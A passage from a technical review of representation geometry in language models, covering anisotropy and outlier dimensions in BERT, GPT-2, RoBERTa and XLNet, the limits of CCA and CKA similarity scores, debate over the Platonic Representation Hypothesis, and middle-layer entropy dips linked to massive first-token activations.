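| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| XLNet | 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
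| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally to the average cosine similarity, each would contribute 0.13%. In these layers of BERT, a single coordinate contributes more than 80%. In GPT-2, three coordinates together contribute 81% in layer 11 and 97% in layer 12. Coordinates that dominate in this way can have much larger values than the rest. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

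Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer. The average cosine never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, and the four models became much more alike. Most of the gap between BERT and GPT-2 in the last layer therefore comes from these few coordinates. The other contrasts Ethayarajh found between the models also shrank. A word's occurrences were clearly more alike than random words in every layer, including GPT-2's last, and intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in a similar way in all four models.

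An outlier dimension with the same value for every token would do little harm, because it would raise all cosines together and barely affect which pairs are most similar. To check whether outlier dimensions behave this way, Timkey and van Schijndel compared each pair's cosine with and without the top coordinates. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines computed without the top coordinate explained only 5% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% when one coordinate was removed, but 23% when three were removed. A few coordinates therefore largely determine which tokens appear similar.

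These coordinates often have unusual values for full stops and for the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between the first tokens of different texts was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens in other positions. This may help explain why GPT-2's intra-sentence similarity was so low in Ethayarajh's study. If the first token's vector is much longer than the others, it dominates the sentence mean, and the remaining words can have a low cosine with that mean even if they are similar to one another.

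Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation, stops any one coordinate from dominating the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the effect on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness, representing each word by its average over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Standardisation brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in almost every layer of every model, with BERT's early layers the main exception. Earlier researchers had found poor agreement with human ratings in the last layers and concluded that these layers lose information about word meaning. After standardisation, cosines from the later layers matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better.

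Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary so much from token to token that they still dominate cosine similarity after centring. The average cosine of centred data can therefore be near zero even when these dimensions still dominate the individual similarities.

Standardisation changes only the researcher's copies of the hidden states, so it does not affect the model's predictions. To test whether the outlier dimensions affect those predictions, Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine changed the probabilities very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions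 was smaller in BERT.

Outlier dimensions may still be useful, however. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes previous work in which removing them from BERT damaged the model, and a coordinate that has no use in the final layer may have mattered in an earlier one. This suggests that a coordinate's contribution to the cosine is a poor guide to its importance.

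### The direction of attention as an explanation

In *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, Bihani and Rayz (2021) found much higher cosines between random words in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA, an encoder that learns to detect replaced words. They concluded that learning from context on only one side makes models more anisotropic. The spread of variance seemed to support this, since the ten largest principal components accounted for 17% to 24% of the variance in BERT and up to 97% in GPT-2.

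Four models are too few to support this conclusion, and XLNet fits poorly into the one-directional group because its training on many prediction orders exposes it to context from both sides. ELECTRA is also an awkward example of low anisotropy. Its hidden states form several tight clusters in different directions, which makes the average cosine low even though the states are not evenly spread.

RoBERTa, which Bihani and Rayz did not include, is a more serious problem for their explanation. Timkey and van Schijndel's average cosines for some other layers show why:

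| Layer | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.627 | 0.612 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 0.342 | 0.705 | 0.466 | 0.563 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 0.745 | 0.885 | 0.884 |

BERT and RoBERTa have the same attention mask and both learn by masked language modelling, but their average cosine similarities differ by 0.36 in layer 7, where BERT and GPT-2 differ by only 0.12. In the last layer, GPT-2 has a higher average than either encoder, but RoBERTa is closer to GPT-2 than to BERT. Differences in training can evidently produce a gap between two encoders as large as the one researchers have attributed to attention direction.

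A stronger test changes the direction of attention within one model. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared Llama decoders with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had converted to bidirectional attention, with further training on masked tokens. The conversion increased the average cosine between random words in all layers, whereas it should have reduced it if the causal mask were the source of the anisotropy.

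This experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the converted models received extra training with a different objective. A model trained mostly under a causal mask may also behave differently from one that never had such a mask. But the result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that causal attention makes hidden states anisotropic and bidirectional attention spreads them out.

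### Is anisotropy inherent in transformers?

The attention mechanism that both kinds of model share might be the main cause of anisotropy if direction is not. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot argue for this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, the study that found anisotropy in character-level, image and audio models. They also tested a single transformer layer with random weights, initialised as in BERT. They added the same vector to every input, to imitate a shared offset, and varied its length. At every length, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. Longer vectors also concentrated more of the attention weight on a few tokens.

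Something similar happened during the training of one MultiBERT model. In most heads, the average query and the average key gradually moved into the same direction or opposite directions. The size of their dot product increased, and attention became sharper. Other seeds gave comparable results. Godey and his co-authors suggest that models benefit from sharp attention and that anisotropy helps produce it. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, not that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Their experiments on queries and keys used only BERT, so even if they are right, this does not explain why GPT-2's average cosine is higher.

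There are counterexamples to the claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. In the same study, the average cosine was low in every layer of the image transformer ViT, and another image transformer, MiT, appeared to be isotropic. Among language models, Machina and Mercer (2024) report in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia decoders have isotropic embedding spaces.

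Anisotropy does not require attention either. ELMo has no transformer-style attention layers, but Ethayarajh found it anisotropic in all layers above the input. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small state-space model. These states are Mamba's running summaries of the text, so the figure is not directly comparable with those for transformers' hidden states.

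The same paper quotes an average cosine of about 0.99 for BERT, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.37 in BERT's last layer. The higher figure is for sentence vectors, each an average over many tokens, and averaging raises the cosine just as it does for the pieces of a split word. If single tokens have a cosine of 0.37 and their individual parts are unrelated, averages of 20 tokens have a cosine of 0.92 and averages of 100 have 0.98. Averaging could therefore explain most of the difference.

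Recent work gives more weight to training as a cause of anisotropy. Bernas and colleagues measured how strongly the gradients concentrated in the directions of greatest early variation. They also removed those directions from the gradients, which usually made the gradients more isotropic than removing an equal number of other directions did. The concentration was generally stronger early in training than late, and they infer that anisotropy develops early and then persists. Their evidence is consistent with this account, but they did not train a model with the altered gradients to test whether its hidden states would become more isotropic.

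In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small decoders, with 4 million to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, and varied settings such as batch size and weight decay (which keeps weights small). They focused on the unembedding matrix, which converts the final hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, and measured its effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, and weaker weight decay lowered it substantially. The average cosine between the matrix's rows followed the effective rank closely. The final hidden states varied much less between training set-ups, so these results do not apply directly to the comparison of BERT and GPT-2.

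Modern decoders also differ greatly from one another. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and reports that the input vectors of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model. Overall, the evidence suggests that transformers tend towards anisotropy, to a degree that depends heavily on their training.

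### Does anisotropy harm performance?

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) evaluated several methods of making representations more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. Ethayarajh had proposed penalising anisotropy during training in the hope of improving models. The idea was plausible because subtracting the mean had improved older word vectors that ignore context, and because vectors in a narrow cone seem to leave most of the available space unused.

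In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) added a term to the fine-tuning objective that could raise or lower isotropy, in the sense of equal variance. Across nine tasks with BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, lower isotropy tended to accompany better performance. For instance, BERT's score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, rose from 87.0 to 87.8. But DistilBERT's accuracy on another task, QNLI, fell from 87.4% to 86.3%.

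Many of the gains were no larger than the variation between random seeds. The method also had two extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances than ordinary fine-tuning to produce a good result. The experiments are therefore better evidence that anisotropy is usually harmless in fine-tuned encoders than that it is beneficial. Rudman and Eickhoff note that encouraging isotropy throughout pre-training might have different effects.

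In tests, the older approach of penalising a high average cosine moved the mean towards the origin but left the variance concentrated in a few directions, with isotropy scores of 0.004 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Studies that relied on this penalty therefore did not really test whether equal variance across directions helps.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments on decoders. Better models tended to have a higher effective rank, but the effective ranks of models with almost the same loss could differ by a factor of two. Average cosine added little information, and no geometric measure reliably predicted performance on downstream tasks.

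Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined the claim that a collapse in rank makes small models deteriorate late in training, as Pythia-14M does. They trained a model of the same size with nearly the same design, and it neither collapsed nor deteriorated. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, had a low effective rank and still did not deteriorate. However, the most collapsed models lost the most performance when their weights were stored at lower precision. They recommend comparing geometry only between models with matched training, a condition that BERT and GPT-2 do not meet.

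Anisotropy more clearly harms the interpretation of models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examines 21 multilingual models at the layers where their languages appear to share the most, and finds that the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors ranges from 0.86 to 0.99. In one group of models, two principal components captured nearly all the variance, whether the hidden states had 1,024 coordinates or 5,120. Probes could still identify the language of a text from the full hidden state, but the information about language lay largely outside those two components. A method that uses only the main components can therefore make it seem that a model has merged its languages when it still represents them separately.

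## One network trained on different objectives, and what similarity scores imply

BERT and GPT-2 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much the training objective affects their activations. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) came closer to isolating this effect by training one transformer design on the same text to predict the next token, fill in masked tokens, or translate. Across layers, the next-token model's hidden states gradually lost the identity of the current word, while the masked model's lost it and then recovered it.

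The study also scored how similar the models' hidden states were overall. Two models with a high score can still compute different things, and models with a low score can behave identically. Even so, researchers have since used such scores to support much broader claims, including that all capable models are converging on one representation of the world.

### Three objectives, one design

Each network had six layers, eight attention heads and hidden states of 512 numbers. The text came from the WMT news translation task, an annual machine translation competition, and the main results use 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. The next-token and masked models were trained on only the English sentences. For translation, Voita and colleagues analysed the part of the network that processes the English sentence. They repeated the experiments with up to 38 million English–French pairs, smaller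 samples and different initial weights, and found the same patterns.

The three models shared their design, training text and initial weights, but differed in more than their objectives. The next-token model could use only earlier words, while the other two could use the whole sentence. The masked model trained on corrupted input and ran for a million steps, whereas the others trained until they stopped improving. Any difference between the models could therefore come from the objective, the attention mask, the training procedure or a combination of them.

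To track a word's identity through the layers, the study estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent. The formula needs discrete categories, so Voita and colleagues collected 5 million hidden states per layer for the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped them into 10,000 clusters by distance. They then measured how much knowing a state's cluster reduces uncertainty about its token. If every cluster contained states from only one token, no uncertainty would remain.

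In the next-token model, information about the input fell from layer to layer. It fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, even though the input sentences in this test were intact. A further test measured information about the word to be predicted. For the masked model, it used only positions where a random word had replaced the original, so that the input differed from the word to be predicted. In both the next-token and masked models, information about the input fell while information about the word to be predicted rose.

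These patterns are unsurprising given the training objectives. When a next-token model processes "They found bats sleeping", later words can draw on the identity of "bats" from the lower layers, but the top-layer state at "bats" only has to predict "sleeping". A masked model has to output "bats" at that position. Its input is sometimes corrupted during training, so it can't simply copy the input and has to combine it with the context before predicting the word. The translation model makes no prediction from these states, but its decoder needs information about which English words to translate into German.

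Voita and colleagues infer that the masked model recovers the word's identity from other words in the sentence. This is plausible, but the clusters mostly reflect the largest differences between hidden states, so the identity could remain in smaller differences and become prominent again later. A second test, which checked whether a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave the same pattern but also relied on distances. "Lost" may therefore mean only that the word's identity no longer has much effect on which states are close together.

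The nearest-neighbour test also showed that, in the next-token model, information about the previous word faded as information about the next one formed, while information about the grammar of the left context rose and then fell. Voita and colleagues suggest that masked models were better starting points for other tasks because a next-token model's top layers discard much of the information about the current word and those before it, and have no access to the words that actually follow. They did not test this explanation.

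Voita and colleagues measured a word's influence by stopping other words from attending to it at one layer and recording how much the other words' states changed. Rare words had an extreme influence in every layer of the next-token model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. They suspected that training on corrupted input had kept the masked model from relying on a word before processing its context. To test this, they retrained the other two models with 10% of input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence disappeared. This difference between the next-token and masked models therefore seems to come from corrupted input, not from the direction of attention.

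### Canonical correlation

Comparing whole layers requires a score that works even when the two models use different coordinates. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the hidden states of both models for the same tokens. It finds one direction in each model's space such that the tokens' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the rows of **X** and **Y** hold the two models' hidden states, the i-th canonical correlation is

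ρᵢ = max corr(**Xw**ᵢ, **Yv**ᵢ),

where the maximum is over the directions **w**ᵢ and **v**ᵢ. The simplest score is the average of the ρᵢ. Voita and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. It is 1 if one set of states is a linear transformation of the other.

Voita and colleagues compared the models' hidden states for all the tokens in 5,000 sentences. Changing the objective altered the hidden states much more than changing the initial weights did, and the masked and translation models were closer to each other than to the next-token model. They give two possible reasons for this similarity: both models can use the whole sentence, and both focus on the current word, to reconstruct or translate it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Training a model to recover hidden words under causal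 attention would help, because it would focus on the current word without access to later ones.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, identified a problem with scores that, like plain CCA, don't change under any invertible linear transformation. If the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are examples, such a score generally gives the same result whatever the states are. Even with plenty of examples, plain CCA gives a direction with hardly any variance the same weight as the direction with the most.

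Their alternative was centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each column's mean from **X** and **Y**, linear CKA is

CKA(**X**, **Y**) = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent procedure is to make a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of examples, and take the cosine similarity between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's hidden states or scaling them all by the same factor does not change it, but stretching them in one direction does. Directions with more variance count for more.

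Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten image-recognition networks that had the same design but different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. They found the correct layer 99.3% of the time with CKA and 11.1% of the time with PWCCA, which is about as often as guessing would. But all the scores performed reasonably well on transformers, so PWCCA's failure on the image networks is not a strong reason to doubt Voita and colleagues' results.

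CKA also needs many examples. For two unrelated matrices of random numbers, each with n examples and p coordinates, its expected value is about

p / (p + n).

With 768 coordinates, the standard linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) score for two unrelated sets of random activations is about 0.88 for 100 examples and 0.008 for 100,000. A high score on a few hundred sentences may therefore mean little. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

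### BERT, GPT-2 and their relatives compared directly

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) applied these scores to released models, including two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, the original GPT, and three versions of ELMo. The test sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text. CKA was fairly high even between models of different kinds, especially in the lower layers, which are closest to the shared input.

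Wu and colleagues got a different result when they matched each coordinate in one layer with the most strongly correlated coordinate in another. The correlations were high between layers of the same model and low between different models. This does not contradict the CKA result, because two models can arrange words in the same way and still differ by a rotation. Within a model, each layer adds to a running sum, which probably keeps the coordinates aligned across layers.

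One version of ELMo suggests that the training objective matters more than the type of network. ELMo learns to predict each word from its left context and, separately, from its right context. Wu and colleagues included a version built from transformers instead of recurrent networks. Its hidden states resembled those of the recurrent ELMo models and GPT more than those of BERT and XLNet, even though BERT and XLNet, like GPT, are also transformers.

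Models from the same family were also more alike than models from different families, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge a confound, since models in the same family usually shared training text as well. To see how much similarity the design alone produces, they compared models with random weights. Untrained GPT-2 models resembled each other more than they resembled untrained XLNet models, and vice versa, so part of the similarity within families does not come from training. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) likewise found that recurrent networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture under both CKA and a variant of CCA.

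Wu and colleagues left open whether a high similarity means that two models have arrived at a similar solution.

### Similar activations, different computations

The similarity of two models' hidden states need not match the similarity of their outputs. Suppose three models each read four sentences, which are polite English, rude English, polite French and rude French. Model A represents each sentence by two numbers. The first is 1 for rude and −1 for polite, and the second is 1 for French and −1 for English. Model A outputs the first number, so it detects rudeness. Model B has the same hidden states but outputs the second number, so it detects French. Model C detects rudeness like A, but its second number is ten times as large.

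For A and C, the matrix **Y**ᵀ**X** has 4 and 40 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

CKA = (4² + 40²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(4² + 400²)) = 0.71.

| Models | Average canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Sentences with the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.71 | 4 of 4 |

CKA is higher between A and the model that does a different job than between A and the model that does the same job. CCA gives both pairs the same score. The error in CKA can be much larger in a wide network. If A had 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and C stretched one unused coordinate further and further, the CKA between them would approach 1/√768, or about 0.04. A single outlier dimension that varies between tokens could have this effect.

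Braun and colleagues repeated their elephant demonstration in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. The hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In their linear networks, they also used regression, a common test of similarity, to predict one network's hidden states from another's. The quality of the fit depended less on whether the two networks performed the same task than on whether their hidden states carried irrelevant information about the input.

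Redundant neurons can also lower similarity scores. Replacing one neuron with k copies, each with 1/k of the original outgoing weight, leaves the output unchanged but multiplies the variance in that direction by k. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push CKA towards zero for two networks that compute the same function. It also argues that networks with minimal solutions to hard tasks should align strongly. Whether a low score is informative therefore depends on how redundant the networks are, which is hard to know for a large language model.

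High scores can mislead because some features take up more of the variance than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks that had learned to compute several features of their input still had hidden states biased towards some of them. The bias depended on factors such as how complex a feature was and how early the network had learned it. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that simpler features tend to be learned first and favored, and that training on the harder feature first reduces this bias. Two language models could therefore have a high CKA because they share simple features that dominate the variance, and still differ in the harder ones.

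Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found some evidence of this problem in image networks. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, they compared a network trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one with random weights. CKA was high between their early layers, although the features these layers detected looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

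### A few extreme points

Davari and colleagues also proved that moving a single example can make CKA collapse. Suppose that two models have identical hidden states for n examples, and then one example moves far away in one of them. That example now accounts for nearly all the variance in the altered model, so CKA mostly compares the other model's states with the distinction between this example and the rest. If the example originally had a typical length, the score approaches roughly

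√D / n,

where D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions share the original variance. With 10,000 examples and a D of 100, CKA falls from 1 to 0.001, although 9,999 hidden states are the same.

Moving a whole group of examples has a similar effect at much shorter distances. Davari and colleagues shifted some of an image classifier's hidden states without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered sets dropped almost to zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy.

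They then retrained the network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to the originals. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when all the layers were made to score as similar, and 85.4% when they were made to score as dissimilar. They also made a chart of the scores resemble a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5%.

Davari and colleagues do not conclude that CKA is useless, and they note that many applications may never involve such changes. Language models are more worrying because they produce extreme points without any manipulation, often for full stops and the first token of a text. CKA could be close to 0 if only one of two models has an extreme state for such a token, and close to 1, whatever the remaining states look like, if both have one for the same token. A comparison of BERT and GPT-2 should therefore report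 CKA with and without these tokens.

It also helps to use more than one score. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes tests on BERT and image networks in which changes in behaviour generally correlated more strongly with orthogonal Procrustes distance than with CKA or PWCCA. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of hidden states remain after the best possible rotation. According to the survey, little research has examined the link between similar representations and similar behaviour.

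### When equal outputs do constrain hidden states

Models with identical outputs are not completely free to differ in their last layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that compute probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(**f**(x)·**g**(y)) / Σ exp(**f**(x)·**g**(y′)),

where **f**(x) is the final hidden state for input x, **g**(y) is an output vector for label y, and the sum is over all labels y′. GPT-2 and BERT both fit this description. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every input, and their vectors span the whole space, their final hidden states must be linear transformations of each other. Their canonical correlations are then all 1, while CKA can still be low, as it is for models A and C.

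Nearly equal output distributions guarantee much less similarity between hidden states than exactly equal distributions do. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models with dissimilar hidden states and lengthened the output vectors, which concentrated the probability on one label. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the two models' output distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their hidden states stayed at or below 0.001.

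The divergence is small because both models give almost all the probability to the same label, and how they divide the rest barely affects it. But the hidden states also depend on those small probabilities. This situation is common in language models because only a few words are plausible at many points in a text. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, including those of unlikely labels, and prove that a small enough value does guarantee similar hidden states.

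Trained networks can behave like the constructed ones. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their final hidden states had only two coordinates, which left unusually little room to place trucks near everything they resemble. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

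None of this gives a reason to expect BERT and GPT-2 to have similar final states. The theorem requires both models to predict the same thing from the same input, which BERT and GPT-2 do not. It also doesn't cover earlier layers.

### Do capable models converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that networks with different objectives, data and even modalities are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. On this view, images and texts are partial observations of the same world, and better models come closer to that world's structure. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes their test, which checks whether two models place the same items close together.

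They also propose what the shared representation would look like. The dot product of the vectors for two events a and b would equal their pointwise mutual information,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. Dot products determine a set of vectors up to rotation, so two models that reached this ideal would have a CKA of 1. The argument could apply to encoders and decoders, because masked prediction and next-token prediction both reward a model for learning which words occur together.

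The evidence for convergence depends heavily on which similarity score is used. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models are more similar only when researchers measure the overlap between items' nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the objection is that some of the apparent alignment may come from a growing number of possible chance correlations.

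Chance similarity can grow with model size. For 1,000 examples, the formula for random matrices gives an expected CKA of 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.62 at a width of 1,600. The highest score over all pairs of layers can also rise by chance as models get deeper, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Larger models could therefore appear to converge even if they had learned nothing in common. The reply corrects for taking the maximum over layers, after which neighbour overlap and CKA show different trends.

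*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cautions that this contrast may depend on the correction procedure. It also shows that the two scores can disagree when the distances in one model are a strictly increasing but nonlinear function of the distances in another. Every item then has the same nearest neighbours in both models, so the overlap is perfect, but CKA can still be low because it depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. Models might therefore converge on which items are nearest to each other without converging on the distances between them.

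CKA can also be higher than neighbour overlap. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared the hidden states of DeepSeek-V3, a large decoder, for English sentences and their Italian translations. Both measures peaked in the middle layers. But when each sentence was represented by the concatenated hidden states of its last 20 tokens, CKA was also very high in the first layers, where neighbour overlap was low.

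Other critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models share some structure but calls the claim about reality unclear. It argues that representations can't converge to the probability distribution of events in the world because that distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a hidden state occurs in response to dogs and to foxes at dusk, the correlation doesn't establish whether the state represents dogs or "dogs or foxes at dusk". Two models could share that correlation without sharing a concept, so the paper recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

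Voita and colleagues found that the objective matters far more than the initial weights, but all their models were small. The hypothesis is about a trend with scale, so this finding does not refute it. A direct test would be to train encoders and decoders of several sizes on the same text and check whether their similarity rises more with size than the similarity between untrained models of the same sizes.

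## Compression in the middle layers of decoders

In the middle layers of many decoders, hidden states concentrate in a few directions and then spread out again before the last layer. Two studies found this pattern in decoders but not in encoders, and one inferred that decoders discard more information about the text. Later work traced much of the effect to a single token, usually the first, whose vector can become thousands of times longer than the others. This difference between encoders and decoders may therefore reveal little about how they represent the other tokens.

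### Two contrasts between encoders and decoders

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the top share of the variance in each layer of many released models. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The decoders were GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT (125 million to 13 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) and Falcon (7 billion), plus a chat version of Llama 2 and an instruction-following version of Falcon. They ran the models on English Wikipedia, pooled each layer's hidden states into batches of at least 4,096, centred them, and averaged the top share over the batches.

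In every decoder, the top share rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. It was more even across layers in the encoders. During training, the top share of two other decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, grew and then levelled off.

Some of the decoders were far larger than any of the encoders, but size alone probably does not explain the difference, because OPT-125M is about as large as BERT-base and still had the bell shape. A more serious problem is that RoBERTa and ALBERT are both variants of BERT, so the flat profile could be a property of BERT's design rather than of encoders in general.

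Skean and colleagues found a similar contrast in prompt entropy, the matrix entropy of the tokens within a single text. They compared BERT-base, Pythia-410M and the state-space model Mamba-370M on passages from Wikipedia. Pythia's entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, while BERT's stayed high throughout. Mamba's entropy varied less across layers than Pythia's but was lower than BERT's.

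They suggest that BERT has less need to discard information because it has access to all the tokens at once, and that Pythia filters out non-local details halfway through the network because it is trained to predict the next token. A comparison of vision models seemed to support this. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image in order, had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. Four vision transformers with other training objectives became steadily more accurate towards the last layers. Skean and colleagues concluded that the dip comes from autoregressive training (predicting each element from the ones before it), whether the data are words or images.

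Mamba also learns by next-token prediction but has no comparable dip, which is a problem for this conclusion. Size could also account for some of the gap between Pythia-410M and BERT-base, because Pythia-410M is almost four times as large, and among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips.

Skean and colleagues also examined two versions of Llama3-8B that other researchers had converted to bidirectional attention. Prompt entropy was higher than in the original model for the version with only unsupervised further training, and lower for the version that also had supervised training. Further training can evidently move entropy in either direction, so comparing these models with the original does not isolate the effect of the attention mask.

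### One extremely long vector

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) links the dip to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of one or a few tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives a common threshold, which requires the largest value in the hidden states to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which have large values across many tokens.

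The study measured prompt entropy and the norm (length) of the first token's vector in six decoders with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 mathematics problems. Within the first few layers, entropy fell as the first token's norm grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in norm and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. LLaMA3-8B was an outlier because its first token's norm was extreme in almost every layer, which left little change to correlate.

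The pattern was similar on code, web text and other mathematics problems. It also appeared in three models with 70 billion to 120 billion parameters, though that test used only one prompt. In Pythia, the long vector and the entropy dip appeared together after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The relative length of the first token's vector matters more than its absolute length. In Gemma-7B, this vector is long from the start, and entropy dips when the other tokens' vectors shrink. Relative length also explains why entropy rises again in the late layers, where the other tokens' vectors grow and the ratio falls from over 1,000 to below 10.

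In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the extreme vector in Qwen3-4B appears abruptly at layer 7, where normalisation and the feed-forward network together amplify the first token. It persists in later layers because each layer adds its output to a running sum. This fits a more detailed measurement by Skean and colleagues, who found that entropy dropped markedly in the running sum, but that the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps were often only mildly compressed before the model added them to it.

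Qwen3-4B has no special token at the start of a text, so its first token can be any word. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that the extreme vector points in almost the same direction for different inputs. It therefore contains little information about the particular text.

### Why entropy falls

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long vector must lower the entropy. Let **x**₀ be the first token's hidden state, M its squared length, and R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Let θᵢ be the angle between **x**₀ and another token **x**ᵢ. The alignment of the other tokens with the first is

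α = (1/R) Σ ‖**x**ᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ,

which is 0 if they are all at right angles to it and 1 if they all lie along the same line. Theorem 1 states that the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

σ₁² is the largest sum of squared lengths that the tokens can have when projected onto a single direction. Projecting them onto the direction of **x**₀ gives exactly M + αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

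Dividing by the total squared length, M + R, gives a lower limit for the top share of the uncentred hidden states:

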